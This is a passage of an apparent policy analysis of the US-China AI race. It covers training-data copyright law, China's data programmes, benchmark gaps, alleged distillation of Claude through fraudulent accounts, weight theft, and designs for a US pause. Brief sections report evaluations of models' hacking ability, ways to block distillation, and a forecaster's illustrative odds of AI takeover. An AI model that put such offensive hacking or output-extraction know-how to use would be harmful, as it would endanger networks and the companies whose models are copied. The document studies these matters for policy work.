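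*World Map Copyright Cases* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) lists three American rulings on whether AI training is fair use, meaning copying that the law allows without permission. In June 2025, the judges in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* accepted that training was fair use, though the judge in the Meta case added that such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026, an appeals court ruled that ROSS Intelligence had no fair-use defence for training a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries, but it distinguished that tool from generative AI (The Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). The large combined case against OpenAI and Microsoft was still pending in November.

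So far, copyright has cost American developers money but has not stopped them from training. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had used pirated books. The settlement was large for a copyright case, but it equals only about 3% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026. A court order to destroy a finished model would do a developer far more damage.

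Chinese law as written is, if anything, less favorable to developers. It lists the permitted uses of copyrighted work, and commercial AI training is not among them (Ran, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *China GenAI Litigation Update*). China's Supreme People's Court published its first guidance on AI disputes in September 2026 but did not settle whether such training is legal. One of its senior judges said opinions were too divided, according to *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (刘, 2026).

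*最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (安然然, 2026) summarises the court's own commentary on the arguments for and against free use. Supporters compare training to human learning and say that a developer could never negotiate with millions of scattered rights holders. Opponents reply that models sometimes reproduce or compete with the works they learned from, and that the statute leaves no room for an exception. The guidance also requires developers who deny infringement to produce evidence of where their training data came from.

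The few Chinese judgments have been mild. A court awarded 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) after a Guangzhou company's image generator produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, but refused to order the deletion of training data, according to Mondaq's *Copyright Infringement Risks and Judicial Practices*. In Shanghai, a court found that a user had infringed copyright by training an image model on a cartoon character. An appeal court upheld the finding and cleared the platform, according to MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026).

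Lawyers disagree about whether a second Ultraman case, in Hangzhou, held that training is fair use. CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology* says it did, and calls it the first Chinese ruling to do so. Ran and colleagues point out that users, not the company, had uploaded the Ultraman pictures and trained models on them. The court mentioned fair use only when it refused to make the platform delete every Ultraman image. Ran and colleagues' reading is more convincing, because nobody had shown that the company trained its own base model on the pictures.

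Chinese companies therefore have a practical advantage, since they face few lawsuits and small damages, but their legal position is no firmer. Beijing could strengthen it but has hesitated. In April 2026 the National Data Administration's draft *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026) proposed to "appropriately expand the boundaries of fair use under copyright". Trivium China described the final version in June as less ambitious and thought the authorities were struggling with intellectual property in data.

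Privacy law restricts Chinese companies too. Under the court's guidance, developers may generally train on personal information that is already public unless the person has refused. Faces and voiceprints require separate consent because the law treats them as sensitive. In *最高法AI新规给大模型训练开了口子*, the lawyer 游云庭 (2026) expects companies to go on keeping their training data secret because they can't fully comply. The state has more freedom than companies. ARI cites a national database of genetic and medical records that the government built to speed up biomedical research.

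### What China's data programmes have produced

Anthropic, which favours chip controls, says Chinese laboratories have "plenty of data". Chinese officials seem less satisfied, at least about data for industry. The final version of their plan covers 19 sectors, from farming to public security, and five newer fields such as robotics and self-driving cars. The April draft called for data suited to each stage of training and for more experts among the people who label it.

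The Chinese government's count of high-quality datasets is growing fast. Hoffman cites a figure of more than 35,000 in June 2025, totaling over 400 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). A year later there were about 120,000, totaling over 1,565 petabytes, according to Xinhua.

Those petabytes have little to do with language models. At about four bytes a token, the 35 trillion tokens used to train LongCat-2.0 would fill 0.14 petabytes. The official total is about 11,000 times as large, so nearly all of it must be video, images, sensor readings and other bulky records. A developer could add all the text it needed without noticeably changing the total. The total may also have risen so quickly because officials are registering data that already existed.

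Quality is a bigger problem than volume. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found that datasets on local data exchanges, state-run marketplaces where companies buy and sell data, are often duplicates or of poor quality. In 2023, 85% of the data on open government platforms was incomplete. The exchanges handled or registered about 20% of China's data transactions in 2024, up from under 5% in 2021, but the big technology companies still keep their best data to themselves. They remember the government's crackdown on their industry that began in 2020 and don't fully trust a state-run market.

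The government is trying to fix both problems. It is expanding its data-labelling pilots from 7 cities to 39, and 14 state-owned companies are to open more than 6 billion records, according to MLex's *China to expand data-labeling pilots to 32 more cities* (2026). State ownership could help, because Beijing can order a state-owned power company or railway to share its records, while Washington would have to persuade or pay a private one. It is still unclear how much those records will improve AI models.

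### Factories, robots and cameras

The evidence for a Chinese data advantage is strongest in surveillance. The state controls many of the cameras already in place, and they record the kind of footage that systems for recognising faces or tracking vehicles need. Anthropic notes that security agencies in Xinjiang have used facial recognition systematically. This experience helps China build better surveillance systems, but it does little to improve a model that writes software.

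China's data advantage in manufacturing is more potential than actual. It has a vast number of factories and industrial robots, which can produce data that isn't on the web. For example, a model that predicts machine failures needs records of many past failures, and the country with more factories should have more of those records. But they are useful only if companies keep them in a consistent form and are willing to share them.

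General-purpose robots need more specific data. A robot learning to pack a box has to connect what its camera sees with the position of its arm and the force in its grip at each moment. Ordinary surveillance footage doesn't include forces, and a model learns very little from a welding robot that repeats one movement all day. 北京市经济和信息化局's *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), a Beijing city list of datasets in demand, includes requests for first-person videos of hands using objects, recordings from robot grippers with force readings, and data from people steering robots by remote control. These requests suggest that China's cameras and factories don't already supply this data.

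China is paying workers to produce training data for robots at state-funded centres in Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Hubei and elsewhere. Low labour costs and a large robot industry should help, and China could have a real lead in this kind of data within a few years. That lead would matter a good deal for robotics, but much less for whether Chinese laboratories could catch up with American frontier models during a pause.

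### Data that developers can make

When real data runs short, developers can use a program or an AI model to make synthetic data. A program can write a million algebra problems and calculate every answer. For harder subjects, a model proposes solutions, a checker rejects the wrong ones, and the developer trains on the rest. Developers can also pay specialists to build training environments, such as a simulated office computer on which an AI agent has to file an expense claim. A script then checks whether the claim is correct.

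This works well for programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check reliably. It is harder for tasks such as legal advice, because an expert has to judge the answer, and for robots, because objects in a simulator don't slip or bend quite as real ones do. If the checker is faulty, training reinforces whatever habits get bad answers accepted.

Spending on training data is still small compared with spending on chips. 环球网's *推动模数共振,国家数据局提出加大对行业高质量数据集投入* (2026) cites estimates that the market for AI training datasets in 2025 was worth 12.3 billion yuan (about $1.8 billion) in China, out of 45.7 billion yuan worldwide. The Chinese figure is just over 1% of what Rhodium Group expects China to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. It leaves out most of the data that developers make for themselves, but the largest Chinese companies could afford even several times as much.

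Compute is harder for China to match than training environments. If a laboratory's model tries each of a million problems 16 times and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, it generates 160 billion tokens in one pass through the set. An American laboratory with seven times as many chips as a Chinese one could allow 112 attempts at each problem in the same time, and so find correct solutions to problems that a model solves only once in a hundred tries. China's software engineers could probably build environments at lower cost than American engineers, but its laboratories would get less training out of each environment.

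## How far Chinese models trail, and how much they draw on American ones

On most tests, the best Chinese models are four to eight months behind the best American ones, even though American companies have several times as much compute. A few tests show a gap of less than two months, and one projection puts it at almost a year. The figures differ largely because they measure different things.

### Counting the months

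The usual way to measure the gap is to count the months between the release of an American model and the release of the first Chinese model to match its score. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that it performed about as well as GPT-5 and better than any Chinese model the centre had tested before. The gap was therefore about eight months.

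CAISI tested the models in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and combined the results with a statistical method used to score exams. CAISI assumes that a model with ability θ has a 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)) chance of solving a task with difficulty δ, and estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. Every additional 200 points triples the odds of success, so GPT-5.5 would solve more than nine in ten of the tasks that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

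The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a similar method with more than 50 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

### Why one model gets several answers

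The tests DeepSeek chose made V4 Pro look much closer to the frontier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives two more estimates of how far the model trails.

| Test of V4 Pro | American model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks DeepSeek reported | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
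| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI, long attack on a simulated network | None (worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) | more than 7 months |
| CAISI, five fields | GPT-5 | about 8 months |

Developers can practise for public benchmarks, and the questions sometimes end up in training data. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of repairing software, V4 Pro scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Public tests don't always understate the Chinese model's deficit, though, since V4 Pro slightly beat Opus 4.6 on a set of hard science problems. CAISI is an American government body and might like to find a large American lead, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

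Leaderboards based on users' votes show even smaller gaps. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found the top American model just 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one on such a leaderboard. Users choose between two anonymous answers, and the site converts their votes into ratings, which are around 1,500 points for the best models. A 2.7% lead is therefore about 40 points, which means that users would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. But many users' questions are too easy to separate two strong models, so the votes can understate the gap in ability.

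Other percentages are also hard to convert into months. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a gap of around 3% by October. A 3% gap could mean a few weeks on a test where scores are rising fast, or a year on one where they have nearly stopped.

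### Kimi K3 and the models nobody could use

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, is the strongest evidence for the view that China has caught up. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a public test of building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 estimated its lag in several ways in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). K3 was about 1.5 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score.

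K3 was much weaker at hacking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, and it never ran code of its choice on the target. The best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. K3 was still dangerous, because it completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts.

scaling01 also tried to estimate how long China would need to match the best American model of the time, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Extending the Chinese trend gave a date of 7 March 2027. The gap then depends on when Mythos "arrived". Anthropic's staff had a version by 24 February 2026, selected partners got it on 7 April, and the public got the similar Fable 5 in June. Counting from those dates gives a gap of more than 12 months, 11 months or 9 months. Outsiders rarely know when a company first had a model internally, so most studies use release dates. These understate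 the American lead when American companies hold models back for longer than Chinese ones do.

Comparisons of open and closed models can overstate how far China trails. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so some studies treat the best open-weight model as a stand-in for China. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models closed. If so, this method will miss those models.

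If the leader speeds up, a follower can be fewer months behind and still be further behind in ability. Epoch AI's four-month gap corresponds to 8 ECI points. According to Epoch AI, the American frontier had been gaining about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate 8 points would take about seven months, so the frontier must have moved faster in 2026.

### The gap in late 2026

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the American lead at four to eight months, which is a fair summary of the broader tests. In hacking, UK AISI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models from most of 2025. Epoch AI put the hacking gap for October at six to seven months.

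Several Chinese models have come out since. In October, Moonshot launched an upgraded Kimi and deliberately limited its ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). It later released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has more parameters than any other open model (People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026)). Xinhua reports that Alibaba's new Qwen4-Max uses 35% fewer tokens than its predecessor at high reasoning effort, and that Zhipu's GLM-5.4 can now interpret images. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same period, so the new Chinese models alone do not show that the gap has narrowed.

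Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a more ambitious model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the launch could slip into 2027, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot usually makes a major release every six months and expects that interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas compute.

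Longer intervals between releases matter because most studies measure the gap when a new Chinese model comes out, which is when it is smallest. If Moonshot is five months behind on release day and the American frontier keeps moving, it will be 11 months behind six months later, just before its next release, and eight months behind on average. With only one release a year, the average would be 11 months, even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. Other Chinese companies release models in between, so the national gap would grow less than Moonshot's. Ahmed's forecast of a gap of up to nine months therefore looks reasonable if the new chip rule holds, though recent hacking tests have not yet shown a gap that large.

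### How a large compute gap becomes a few months

Better algorithms shorten a country's lag if it learns of them as soon as the leader does. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year, a country with a seventh of the leader's total is about two years behind (ln 7 / ln 2.5 = 2.1). If shared algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, the lag falls to about one year (ln 7 / ln (2.5 × 3) = 0.97).

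The assumption of a threefold gain is roughly in line with Epoch AI's data on individual models.

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (10^24 operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139 |
| Grok 3 | United States | February 2025 | 350 | 139 |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | August 2025 | 4.9 | 140 |
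| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145 |

DeepSeek-R1, released 22 months after GPT-4, did far better with about a fifth of the compute, which implies an efficiency gain of at least 2.5-fold a year. R1 also matched Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, with almost 90 times less compute. But Grok 3 used an unusually large amount of compute for its score, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reached the same score with about as little as R1. American developers can also build efficient models, but they have had less need to. The figures exclude the compute used for experiments, and Epoch AI calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

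Much of the remaining difference comes from comparing countries when the competition is between companies. Several frontier developers and many other businesses share the United States' chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e, and all Chinese companies together could use about 2.7 million. A Chinese company with a fifth of the Chinese total would have about a third as much as OpenAI and, by the same formula, would lag by just under seven months. Smaller Chinese laboratories have much less than a fifth, but they can put a large share of what they have into one model.

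Followers also run fewer failed experiments. OpenAI's o1-preview showed in September 2024 that a model could become much better at hard problems by reasoning at length before it answered. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. OpenAI had not published its method, but DeepSeek's researchers knew that the approach worked. They published much more about their own version than OpenAI had. Researchers who change jobs also take ideas with them. A Chinese laboratory can therefore skip many of the experiments that an American one needed its extra chips to run.

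Models with similar scores can cost different amounts to run. scaling01 notes that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, probably more than Opus 4.8, and needs more reasoning than American models. Other Chinese models are cheap. In UK AISI's network attack test, a full-length run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro, although prices reflect profit margins as well as running costs.

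### What distillation transfers

Distillation could explain some of the rest. A company that owns a strong model can train a weaker one to match the probabilities the strong model assigns to every possible next token, which reveal a lot about how the strong model predicts text. Outsiders usually see only the finished text, so they have to train their own models to imitate the strong model's answers or use the strong model to grade their models' attempts.

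A student model can learn whatever shows in the text this way, such as how to split a problem into steps, when to run a program or search for a file, and what a thorough answer looks like. Developers would otherwise have to pay experts for such examples or use more compute on reinforcement learning. The student mostly improves on the kinds of task for which the developer has collected answers. It also needs to be fairly capable already to learn from them, since a small model may copy the wording of a mathematical proof and still fail on the next problem.

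Distillation does not give the follower the strong model's weights, design or training methods. It does not provide chips either, and Anthropic itself says laboratories need a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively. Outsiders cannot distil a model that its developer keeps entirely in-house.

### The allegations of 2026

The largest published count comes from Anthropic, which said in February and June 2026 that four Chinese companies had collected answers from its Claude models through fraudulent accounts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, adds up the claims to at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts.

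| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | over 13 million |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 |

The Alibaba figure covers almost 25,000 accounts over only 45 days in spring 2026, which works out to about 26 exchanges per account per day. A busy programmer might make that many, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to spot by looking at individual accounts.

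If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, Alibaba's exchanges would total about 58 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the 35 trillion that Meituan used to pretrain LongCat-2.0. Distillation on this scale could not replace pretraining, but it would provide a very large amount of data for fine-tuning, which typically takes millions of examples.

Nobody outside Anthropic has verified these counts, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Some of the traffic may also have had other purposes, such as an Alibaba engineer using Claude to write ordinary code. Many people in China reach American models through resellers that hide where a request comes from, and SCSP points out that using a reseller does not prove distillation.

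The accused companies have released little information that outsiders could use to check the claims. Zhipu, which is not one of the four companies Anthropic accused, did not immediately respond when reporters asked about the delay to GLM-5.5. SCSP reports that Alibaba denied a separate accusation about chips.

Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) describes a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other records, which show Chinese organisations using the output of leading American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation, or training on another model's output, a shortcut that spares laboratories the cost of building their own data. This is good evidence that distillation is common in China, even if its exact extent is uncertain. Reuters adds that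 it is legal and common elsewhere too. The dispute is mainly about fake accounts and broken terms of service.

### Can American companies stop it?

An AI company can check customers' identities, look for groups of accounts that send similar requests, and block those it suspects. It can also show users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, which leaves less to copy. Companies can warn each other about customers they have banned, who may otherwise move to a competitor. But stricter checks annoy honest customers, and summaries can make it harder for developers to find a model's mistakes.

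Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that distillation through deception is illegal, and to make it easier for American companies to share information about it. A House committee has unanimously approved a bill on the subject. Such a law would be hard to enforce against a company in China, but the US government could punish the company in other ways, such as by restricting its access to chips.

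The safeguards may be starting to work. One of the people who spoke about GLM-5.5 said that better protection against distillation partly caused the delay. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the safeguards and limits on compute are also delaying DeepSeek. Zhipu's delay is some of the best evidence that distillation matters, because a company that could easily do without American models' answers would not have to wait for them. But this evidence rests on one anonymous person's account, and the new chip rule could also be delaying the model.

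### How much of China's progress comes from copying?

AI Futures Project says that "much of China's progress" comes from distillation and from algorithms that Americans discovered. It gives no percentage and does not separate the two. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, call the influence of distillation "plausibly significant". scaling01 says only that the share is above zero.

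Moonshot and Zhipu have improved faster than American companies on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025, which is one argument that Chinese models draw heavily on American ones. scaling01, who found this pattern, lists other explanations: catching up is easier than leading, the index covers skills that are easy to train for, and selecting the two fastest-improving Chinese companies makes Chinese progress look faster.

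K3's uneven results also don't settle whether Moonshot copied American models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that K3's poor hacking scores fit the accusation. They might, since American companies block many hacking requests, which leaves less for a rival to copy. But a model trained mainly to write software would show the same pattern without any copying.

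Anthropic's numbers also fit poorly with the ranking of Chinese models. DeepSeek had by far the fewest alleged exchanges, yet in April CAISI rated its V4 Pro the best Chinese model it had tested. Alibaba had the most, but its Qwen3.7-Max ranked below K3 in July. The counts cover different periods and only one American company, so this is weak evidence against a large effect from copying. Still, it suggests that the number of copied answers is a poor guide to how much a company gained from them.

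The timing also supports this. According to SCSP, the gap on Epoch AI's index fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the catching up therefore happened more than a year before Anthropic published its first count. Earlier, undetected copying could have contributed, and SCSP warns that benchmark scores cannot distinguish China's own engineering from distillation.

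A proper test would be to train the same model twice, once with answers from American models and once without. Chinese laboratories could do this but have little reason to publish the result. Until someone publishes such a test, the evidence supports the claim that distillation saves Chinese developers time and money, but not any particular estimate of how many months it saves.

### Theft

Stealing a model's weights would give the thief all its skills at once, including those the developer never offered to the public. At 4 bits per parameter, a model the size of K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. AI Futures Project says China could get superhuman systems right after American companies build them, because those companies are "far from" being secure against a determined government. Its argument does not rely on a known theft.

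Stolen methods could be almost as valuable as stolen weights and harder to trace. A researcher can describe an important change to a training run in a few sentences, and a company that receives the idea can test it and present it as its own. A more efficient method also lets a company do more with the chips it already has, while stolen weights still need chips to run on.

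## How long China would need to catch up if the United States paused alone

In a July 2026 post, AI Futures Project estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if American developers halted. The same post puts the capability gap at four to eight months. It doesn't explain how the two estimates are related, but a simple model connects them.

### Gap divided by speed

By the time Chinese developers match an American model, American developers have normally built a better one, but they wouldn't during a pause. If Chinese developers are G months behind when American work stops, and then slow to a fraction s of their earlier speed, they catch up after T = G / s months.

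If T is 12 and G is between 4 and 8, s is between one third and two thirds. AI Futures Project's figures therefore imply that China would lose a third to two thirds of its speed without new American models and methods to learn from. Nobody has measured s, so the table illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast.

| Gap at the start | Months at one-third speed | Months at half speed | Months at two-thirds speed | Months at full speed |
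|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 months | 18 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| 8 months | 24 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 12 months | 36 | 24 | 18 | 12 |

The gap at the start could be larger than eight months. American companies have models they haven't released, and a halt that covered those would freeze the frontier above the level of the public models. 祁瑞峰, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, argued in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026) that the American lead had widened again. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index in December, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Part of the widening came from a new, harder version of the index, since the same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old one.

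The value of s depends on how much of China's progress is its own. tilmanr and Schaeffer distinguish homegrown progress, which relies on domestic chips, researchers and data, from progress that comes from the United States. Sources of the second kind include smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the help that American models give Chinese engineers. A pause would affect these sources unevenly. Smuggled chips would be as useful as before, but the supply of new American methods would end.

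The growth rates used earlier for the compute gap give a rough range. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, normal progress is 7.5-fold a year. During a pause, Chinese compute might still grow 2.5-fold a year if companies can keep buying and renting foreign chips. It would grow 1.2-fold if they could add only the 1.1 million H100e that Chinese factories make in 2026 to the 5.3 million they can already use. In the slowest case below, s is (ln 1.2 + ½ ln 3) / ln 7.5, or 0.36.

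| Growth of Chinese compute in a year | Speed of Chinese algorithmic progress | s | Time to close a six-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | Half | 0.36 | 17 months |
| 1.2-fold | Full | 0.64 | 9 months |
| 2.5-fold | Half | 0.73 | 8 months |
| 2.5-fold | Full | 1.0 | 6 months |

If algorithmic progress halves, cutting China off from foreign chips would roughly double the time it needs to catch up. AI Futures Project made its estimate before the November rule on remote access. If the United States enforces that rule, China would probably need more than a year to close a six-month gap, unless American models leak.

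A leak reduces the gap itself. If China starts six months behind and closes the gap at half speed, it needs 12 months to catch up. After three months, it has closed 1.5 months of the gap and 4.5 remain. If stolen methods then close half of the remainder, China needs 4.5 more months to close the last 2.25 months of the gap, and the total time falls from 12 months to 7.5. Stolen weights could close the whole gap as soon as Chinese engineers had them running.

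The rate at which the compute needed to match a fixed model falls provides another check on the estimate. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that it falls 60-fold each year. The data for some ranges of ability imply a 16 to 26-fold fall, and a reply to the post argues that the overall estimate is too high. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. If the compute needed fell 60-fold a year, the Chinese laboratory could match a fixed American model in under four months without new chips. At 16-fold it would need more than five months, and at threefold about 14. The faster rates are probably due in part to distillation from ever better models, which a pause would end.

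### What the inputs do while American training stops

Unless the pause also stops data centre construction, both countries will keep adding chips. American data centres hold roughly 36 million H100e at the end of 2026 and would hold 90 million a year later at 2.5-fold growth. If the compute Chinese companies can use grew from 5.3 million to 6.4 million over the same year, the American lead in compute would widen from 7 times to 14 times, even as the gap in models closed. If the pause also halted new data centres, American compute would stay at 36 million and the lead would shrink to under 6 times, or to under 3 times if Chinese compute grew 2.5-fold. IFP mentions a recent proposal to ban AI data centres and warns that such a ban would slow AI research and take away computing power that could help solve other problems.

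The added chips would help American developers when they restarted. By the same growth rates, 2.5 times as much compute would provide about 45% of a year's normal progress, so the first large training run after a one-year pause could regain five or six months. AI Futures Project worries about a similar effect under international agreements, where idle compute could produce a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended. In a unilateral pause, the effect would help the United States against China, but it would also cause the kind of sudden jump in ability that the pause was meant to prevent.

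Electricity matters only to the extent that new chips arrive to use it. China has enough power for the chips it is likely to get in a year, while American companies would still need new grid connections for the chips they added.

Researchers in both countries would keep working. Chinese researchers could run experiments as before, while American researchers could make existing models cheaper to run and prepare training data for later. AI Futures Project considers these two American activities the biggest loopholes in a full halt, but they would be useful for keeping a lead.

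Distillation would help China less as the pause went on, because American models would no longer be improving and Chinese developers would soon have little left to learn from them. China's progress would therefore probably be fast at first and slow as its models came close to the American ones. A full halt might even make distillation easier at first. If American companies had to use all their chips to serve customers, they would have a great deal of capacity to sell, and some of the buyers would use it for distillation.

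### Designs for a pause

AI Futures Project describes a full halt as a stopgap and prefers designs that let some research continue.

| Design | Rule for American developers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Full halt | All compute serves outside customers | Work has to restart from a standstill |
| Compute floors | At least 70% serves outside customers and 25% goes to published safety research | Auditors must check how companies use their chips |
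| Older AI for research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Auditors must recognise AI research when they see it |
| Risk cap | Outside assessors must put the risk below a limit, such as 1% a month | The risk estimates are subjective |

The compute floors would leave 5% of compute for making models more capable. Publishing safety research is meant to stop companies from disguising capabilities work as safety work, since a company that did so would pay for the compute and share the results with its rivals. AI Futures Project still assumes that the safety work would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, for an effective total of 10%. OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training in 2025, so the floors would cut the effective amount to about a fifth of that.

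Research would slow by less than that. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times as much compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, so speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. A fifth of the compute would then give about 45% of the speed. If American developers continue at a fraction u of their old speed, the time to catch up becomes G / (s − u).

| Chinese speed | Full halt (u = 0) | Compute floors (u = 0.45) |
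|---|---|---|
| Half | 12 months | 10 years |
| Two thirds | 9 months | 28 months |
| Full | 6 months | 11 months |

These figures also assume a six-month gap at the start. The ten years should not be taken literally, because a small change in either country's speed would change it greatly. China would also move somewhat faster than in a full halt, since American models would still be improving and it could copy them. But the comparison shows why pacing is much easier to defend against the China objection than a halt. The drawback is that American models keep getting more capable, which leaves safety researchers less time than a halt would.

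The nine-month rule for AI assistants would hardly slow a company whose researchers still do most of the work, but would slow it a lot once AI did most of it. Since the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by four to eight months, American researchers would have assistants slightly worse than China's best, though many more of them.

In AI Futures Project's example of a risk cap, a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. A cap might reduce that to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Judging by these illustrative numbers, the group seems to think one country can gain little safety by acting alone.

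Any of these designs can include a promise to speed up again. Parrack proposes tying American research to China's, for example at twice China's level. Suppose the United States had nine times China's compute. If China used half its compute for research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for deployment (8.5 compared with 0.5). If the lead were 7 to 1 and three American companies each matched China's research, the ratio would be 11 to 1. One weakness, which Parrack considers, is that China might pool its chips when American companies can't. At the end of 2025, a pooled Chinese project could have used the equivalent of about 2.7 million H100 chips, compared with OpenAI's 1.7 million.

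OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that this measure ignores reinforcement learning. Models with similar loss can differ widely in capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss alone would therefore leave American developers room to advance, which would help protect their lead over China but make the limit less effective.

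People disagree about how long a pause would have to last. Amodei wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he had called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct". He still opposes a full stop, calling it "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and asks instead for speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement. His company would keep selling models under such limits.

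Lifland (2026), writing for AI Futures Project, replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that reducing risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research immediately and negotiate with China. He would resume research only if talks failed, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing. The American lead might just cover the time Amodei thinks is needed, but if Lifland is right, no unilateral pause would be enough, however it was designed.

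### What ordinary safety rules cost

Most safety laws don't involve a pause. Those under discussion in late 2025, such as California's SB 53, required companies to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published at that time, Scott Alexander estimated how much such laws would affect the American lead. He started with a tenfold advantage in compute, which he considered worth one to two years.

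Alexander estimated the cost of the testing from the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test AI models, which are about $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumed a large company would spend $25 million on the same work, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would raise the cost to about 1%. He added another 1% for the next round of rules, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. Together, these costs would reduce the tenfold lead to about 9.8-fold.

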